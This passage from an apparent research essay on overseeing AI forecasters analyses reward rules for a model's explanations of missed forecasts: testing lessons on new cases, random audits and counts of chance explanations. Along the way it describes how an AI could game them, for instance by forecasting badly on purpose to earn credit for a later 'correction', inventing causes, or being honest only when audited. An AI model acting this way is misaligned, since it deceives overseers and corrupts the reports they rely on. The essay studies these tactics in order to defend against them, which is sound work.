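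Asking for more specific cruxes didn't raise the overlap. Reading a single finished forecast worked better than asking in advance, but still found fewer of the cruxes than a random sample of the same size would have. An overseer who wants to know what an AI's forecast depends on should therefore have it forecast several times and compare the results. This is practical because the researchers found a way to match cruxes with an estimated 86 times less computing than an AI judge would need.

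The study is limited because it used mostly small models and counted every crux equally. The models may have foreseen the few cruxes that mattered most. The points on which forecasts disagree also aren't necessarily what caused the outcome. If all nine forecasts omit the warm sea, comparing them won't reveal it.

Stating cruxes in advance can also fail if the AI lists so many that one is bound to look relevant afterwards. The overseer could limit the list to three, or require a conditional forecast for each crux and score all the forecasts. The rule as a whole follows from the theory of proper scoring. Researchers have measured how well models name cruxes, but they don't seem to have trained a model to name them in order to explain misses.

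### Paying for better forecasts on new cases

If the AI explains a missed forecast as a mistake, it implies that it should forecast differently next time. The overseer can require the AI to state which future cases the lesson covers and what probability it would now give them. The overseer then scores the old forecast and the revised one on each new case, and sets the AI's reward equal to the average improvement in Brier score.

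An explanation that attributes the miss to chance includes no proposed change, so its reward is exactly zero. The reward is also zero for claiming that the storm was bound to arrive but nobody could have known it, however well that claim seems to fit the facts.

Suppose the AI blames the warm sea and raises its forecast for similar days from 20% to 50%, but 20% was right. On a rainy day, the revised forecast has a squared error of 0.25 instead of 0.64, a gain of 0.39. On a dry day, the error is 0.25 instead of 0.04, a loss of 0.21. It rains on one in five such days, so the change loses 0.09 on average (0.2 × 0.39 − 0.8 × 0.21 = −0.09). If the chance of rain on such days really is 50%, the same change gains 0.09 on average.

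With a false lesson, the results for single days have a standard deviation of 0.24, so the average of *n* independent days has a standard error of 0.24/√*n*. The loss of 0.09 reaches two standard errors at about 29 days. More generally, if the correct forecast is *p* and a false lesson moves it by *d*, the mean loss is *d*², the standard deviation is 2*d*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), and the number of cases needed is 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²:

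| Correct forecast | Forecast after the false lesson | Mean loss per case | Standard deviation | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 29 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 256 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.0016 | 0.008 | 99 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 1,584 |

The overseer needs this many cases to judge one particular lesson, but the incentive works with fewer. The AI's expected reward for the warm-sea story is −0.09 whether the overseer tests it on one day or a hundred, and luck averages out over thousands of lessons. But the overseer must give negative rewards for losses. If a lesson could earn 0.39 on a rainy day and zero on a dry one, a false lesson tested on a single day would earn 0.078 on average, so the AI would gain by inventing causes.

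Forecasters have tested lessons in this way without paying for them. Chang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastCompass*, had a model review its forecasts after each week's questions resolved and write notes for later weeks. The notes recorded which factors to check for each type of question and how far to trust them. The researchers compared these notes with ordinary reflections, in which the model simply wrote down what had gone well or badly. Here are the average Brier scores on later questions, summed over all possible outcomes:

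| Model and question set | No notes | Ordinary reflections | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Prophet Arena | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.075 |
| GPT-5-mini, FutureX | 0.241 | 0.203 | 0.187 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, Prophet Arena | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.118 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, FutureX | 0.266 | 0.252 | 0.216 |

So a model can write a sensible reflection on its misses that does not improve its forecasts on later questions, and only a test on those questions shows whether it helps. The size of the best result is a little odd, because GPT-5-mini scored 0.109 when it analysed the Prophet Arena questions with evidence from after the outcome, worse than the 0.075 it scored beforehand with structured notes. Chang and colleagues suggest that hindsight had made it overconfident.

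Other work is less encouraging about notes. *ForecastGym* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash's notes to itself steadied its forecasts more than they improved them. The model's main accuracy score was 0.228 with notes and 0.237 without any memory, while the average change between successive forecasts fell from 0.084 to 0.045. Errors in the notes could also persist. A false lesson about warm seas might therefore make an AI look more consistent without making it more accurate.

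A developer can also use new cases to decide whether to adopt a lesson. In *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), a program forecasts how well changes to an AI agent will work, and a revised version of the program can replace the current one only if it does better on the next block of records. A block can be as short as two records. In the rain example, a false lesson would pass a two-day test 36% of the time, because one rainy day would be enough. With 29 days, it would pass about 2% of the time.

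Outside forecasting, researchers have rewarded models directly for writing useful lessons. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) had models reflect on failed attempts at arithmetic puzzles and software commands, then try again. They rewarded only the words of the reflection, and only if the second attempt succeeded. This training raised one small model's first-try accuracy on the commands from 66.4% to 72.2%, and its accuracy after reflecting and retrying from 69.4% to 77.3%. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) trained one model to write advice for another doing household tasks in a text-based game. On one type of task that the adviser hadn't seen in training, the other model succeeded 49.2% of the time with the trained adviser's best advice and 42.4% with an untrained adviser's.

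Both methods scored lessons by repeating the tasks that had produced them. That is reasonable for a puzzle, where failure means a mistake, but with forecasts it would reward hindsight. If the overseer tested the warm-sea lesson on the day of the concert, the best-scoring lesson would be to say 100%, which would improve the score from 0.64 to 0 but teach the AI nothing it could use in other forecasts. Lessons have to be tested on new cases whose outcomes the AI doesn't know, and the AI must fix the conditions of the lesson before it sees those cases.

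Revisions are easier to test in forecasting than in these tasks because a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. The overseer can score the old and revised forecasts on the same days without committing to either. In a game, an agent that follows a lesson can't also see what would have happened without it. *VRL-Bench* (2026) describes the risk that an agent commits all its remaining attempts to one account of a failure.

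The rule rewards explanations that improve forecasts, even if they are false. Suppose a wind pattern brings both warm water and storms. An explanation that attributes the storms to the warm water will improve forecasts, so the rule will reward it, although warming the water would not cause rain. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the explanation to prevent floods, but not for someone who only wants better forecasts.

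An AI could also try to increase its reward by forecasting badly on purpose. Suppose it believes the chance of rain is 50% but says 20%, which lowers its expected score by 0.09. If it rains, as it will half the time, the AI can pretend to discover its mistake. If the overseer rewards the total improvement over 30 new cases, the AI then gets 30 × 0.09 = 2.7, for an expected reward of 1.35. Rewarding the average improvement instead cuts the expected reward to 0.045, less than the AI lost on the bad forecast. But then a lesson that improves ten forecasts a year gets the same reward as one that improves a thousand by the same amount.

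### When new cases are rare

With ten unusually warm days a year, it takes about three years to collect 29 cases. Using past cases can shorten the wait if the AI is given only material published by the time of each case, as in the test by Wang and colleagues. This works only if the AI didn't learn the outcomes in training, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that resolved questions may be in a model's training data.

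There may never be enough cases to test a lesson about coups or financial crises. To show that a lesson wrongly raised the chance of a coup from 1% to 5%, an overseer would need about 99 independent cases and could expect only one coup among them. The formula is rough when so few events happen. Political events also tend to be correlated. If the correlation between outcomes is 0.1, even an unlimited number of cases gives no more information about their average than ten independent cases would.

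The AI can sometimes propose a broader lesson that covers more cases. If it blames a coup on unpaid soldiers, the overseer can test the lesson on mutinies and desertions too. The overseer can also pool cases across lessons. Three new cases provide little evidence about any one explanation, but 100 explanations with three cases each give 300 cases in total. If those cases are independent and the lessons are like the warm-sea story, the average loss of 0.09 would have a standard error of only 0.014. The overseer would learn that the AI's explanations were generally worthless, but not which ones were wrong.

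### Auditing a random sample

If the overseer can rerun events, carefully checking a few explanations can keep forecasters honest in many. The overseer picks explanations at random, checks the forecast probability or the named cause by replaying a saved game or running a large ensemble of simulations, and rewards the forecaster according to the result.

The share of explanations to audit depends on the reward the AI gets for the rest. Suppose the overseers who approve stories 70% of the time and chance explanations 40% of the time, whatever the truth, audit a share *m* of explanations. They give a reward of 1 to audited explanations that are true and unaudited ones that they approve, and 0 to all others. After a chance miss, the truth gets a higher average reward if *m* > 0.3(1 − *m*), so they have to audit more than 23% of explanations. If the reward for a true explanation in an audit is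 ten times the reward for approval, 3% is enough. The overseers should choose at random which explanations to audit, because an AI that could tell which ones would be audited might be honest only in those.

Replays take a lot of compute, so the overseer might use their results to train a judge that needs less. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) did something similar with Freeciv, the strategy game that other researchers have used to test forecasters. Their judge compared descriptions of two positions and predicted which would lead to the higher final score. They trained it on 10,800 pairs, labeled using games that the computer players or an AI agent had played to the end.

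On pairs from new games in which the position with the higher visible score went on to do worse, the trained judge was right 77.5% of the time. Five leading models without this training, including GPT-6 Astra, were right between 26% and 34% of the time. Warning them that visible scores can mislead raised their accuracy only to between 32% and 38%. Accuracy below 50% isn't surprising here, since the researchers had picked pairs on which the visible score pointed to the wrong position. The trained judge was also the most accurate on ordinary pairs, at 87.8%, so it hadn't simply learned to choose the position with the lower score.

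The researchers trained two judges on the same pairs, changing only the labels. One judge learned from the outcomes of the games and the other from the preferences of GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge trained on outcomes was right on 61.0% of the misleading pairs, while the judge trained on preferences was right on 39.1%, not much better than GPT-5.6 Sol itself. By analogy, a reward model trained on overseers' approval will probably share their tendency to be swayed by stories, while one trained on replays might not. This is an inference, because the judges compared positions, not explanations.

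The judge did much worse under a different set of game rules, where it was right on 59.2% of the misleading pairs. The overseers in the example have to audit 35% of explanations instead of 23% if their auditors are right 77.5% of the time, and 62% if their auditors are right 59.2% of the time. A judge trained on saved games might do even worse with real elections, and overseers would have no replays to check it against.

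The judge had mixed results as a reward for training an AI to play the game. It helped most when training started with 80 turns left, raising the final score by 8.94 points, compared with 5.04 for a reward based on the final score alone. Over the full 120 turns, it did no better than the final-score reward, apparently because it couldn't distinguish between early positions.

Overseers can't replay real weather, but they can audit an AI's forecast against an ensemble from a separate physics-based model, if the two models don't share the same flaws. For elections and mergers, the overseer can at best audit the AI's logs for skipped documents or confused units. Auditors should then read logs from successful forecasts as well as misses, without knowing which are which. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, built something similar into a forecasting system that learns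 from its own record. The component that evaluates the forecaster's behaviour isn't given the outcomes, so hindsight can't bias it. Their system ranked first on a weekly forecasting leaderboard three weeks in a row, but it also trains on outcomes, so the ranking is little evidence of whether hiding them from the evaluator helps.

### Counting how often the AI blames chance

An overseer who can't check individual explanations can still count how many misses the AI attributes to chance. The AI's stated probabilities limit how many it can plausibly explain this way. In the earlier example, an AI gave an 80% probability to each of 100 events and had 32 misses instead of the expected 20. If it attributes 30 of them to chance, some of those explanations are probably false.

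The record doesn't show how many chance explanations would have been right. Perhaps 80 of the forecasts were sound, and 16 of them missed. The other 20 should have been 20% forecasts but were affected by a units bug, and 16 of those missed too. Then chance explains 16 misses. Or perhaps every forecast should have been 68%, and no chance explanation was right. In both cases, the correct number is below 20, the number of misses that calibration implies. Apart from sampling noise, that number is a ceiling on honest chance explanations, not a target.

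Too few chance explanations are harder to interpret. Suppose there are exactly 20 misses and the AI names a cause for 18 of them. The AI may have invented causes, but it may also have found real differences between the events. Half of them might have had a 90% chance and half a 70% chance, which would still produce 20 misses on average, and a better forecaster would have told the two groups apart. The overseer should treat a low count as a reason to audit, not as proof that the AI invented causes.

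Wang and colleagues point out that a good Brier score can hide overconfidence, so the check needs a separate measure of calibration. It also helps to ask the AI each question several times and average the answers. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to separate bias, useful information and noise, which is variation in forecasts unrelated to the outcome. If the AI forecasts 10% on one run and 30% on the next, some of its misses come from that variation, and an overseer who checked only one run could mistake them for bad luck.

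The count is easy to game if it is used as a reward. An AI could pick 20 of the 32 misses at random, blame them on chance, and pass. It could also pass by forecasting the town's average chance of rain every day. Developers routinely measure calibration, but nobody seems to have tried the rule on explanations.

### Whether the AI would gamble on stories

When the overseer penalizes explanations that make forecasts on new cases worse, an AI that names a cause can lose as much reward as it can gain. Without that penalty, if wrong explanations and chance explanations both earned zero, the AI would have nothing to lose by naming a cause and hoping to be right.

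Suppose the AI thinks there is a 25% chance that it made an error and should have said 50%, and a 75% chance that 20% was right. Raising the forecast to 50% has an expected reward of 0.25 × 0.09 − 0.75 × 0.09 = −0.045. The AI's beliefs imply a forecast of 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 20% = 27.5%, and proposing that figure has an expected reward of 0.075², or about 0.006, which is better than proposing 50% or staying at 20%. The AI therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the honest explanation, that the miss was probably due to chance but that a slightly higher forecast would be wise next time.

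Honesty has to pay both after a chance miss and after a real error. Here is how four rules compare when the forecast was 20% and a real error means that it should have been 50%:

| Rule | Chance miss: chance explanation | Chance miss: false story | Real error: chance explanation | Real error: true cause | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only for the forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No difference |
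| Pay for improvement on new cases | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Approval, with a quarter of explanations audited | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.78 | Yes, narrowly |
| Approval, plus a 20-point bonus for chance | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | No |

An overseer who counts chance explanations and finds too few can add a bonus for them, as in the last row, but no bonus can make honesty the best strategy if approval doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true. Counting is more useful alongside a rule that does depend on the truth, because the overseer can then use the count to tell when the bonus is too large or too small.

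Rewarding both the forecast and improvement on new cases gives the forecaster a reason to be honest after both kinds of miss, as long as the overseer rewards the average improvement and penalizes losses. The forecast reward discourages deliberate mistakes, and testing on new cases separates useful lessons from false ones. The overseer must also remove approval from the reward or give it much less weight. If approval favors stories by 30 percentage points, improvement needs more than 3.3 times the weight of approval for the loss of 0.09 to outweigh that advantage.

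This combination could still teach an AI to blame chance too often. Suppose that early in training, only 30% of the causes it names are real. Naming a cause then earns 0.3 × 0.09 − 0.7 × 0.09 = −0.036 on average, so training may discourage the AI from looking for causes before it has learned to find them. If the AI made many errors, the overseer could detect this because the number of chance explanations would exceed the ceiling. The overseer could then audit more misses and show the AI the errors it had overlooked.

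No combination of these rules covers an event with no similar cases and no simulation, such as the first coup in a stable democracy. The overseer can score the forecast and any conditional forecasts the AI made beforehand, and can check the logs for plain mistakes. The overseer has nothing else to measure the explanation against, so any further reward for it would depend on how it sounds.
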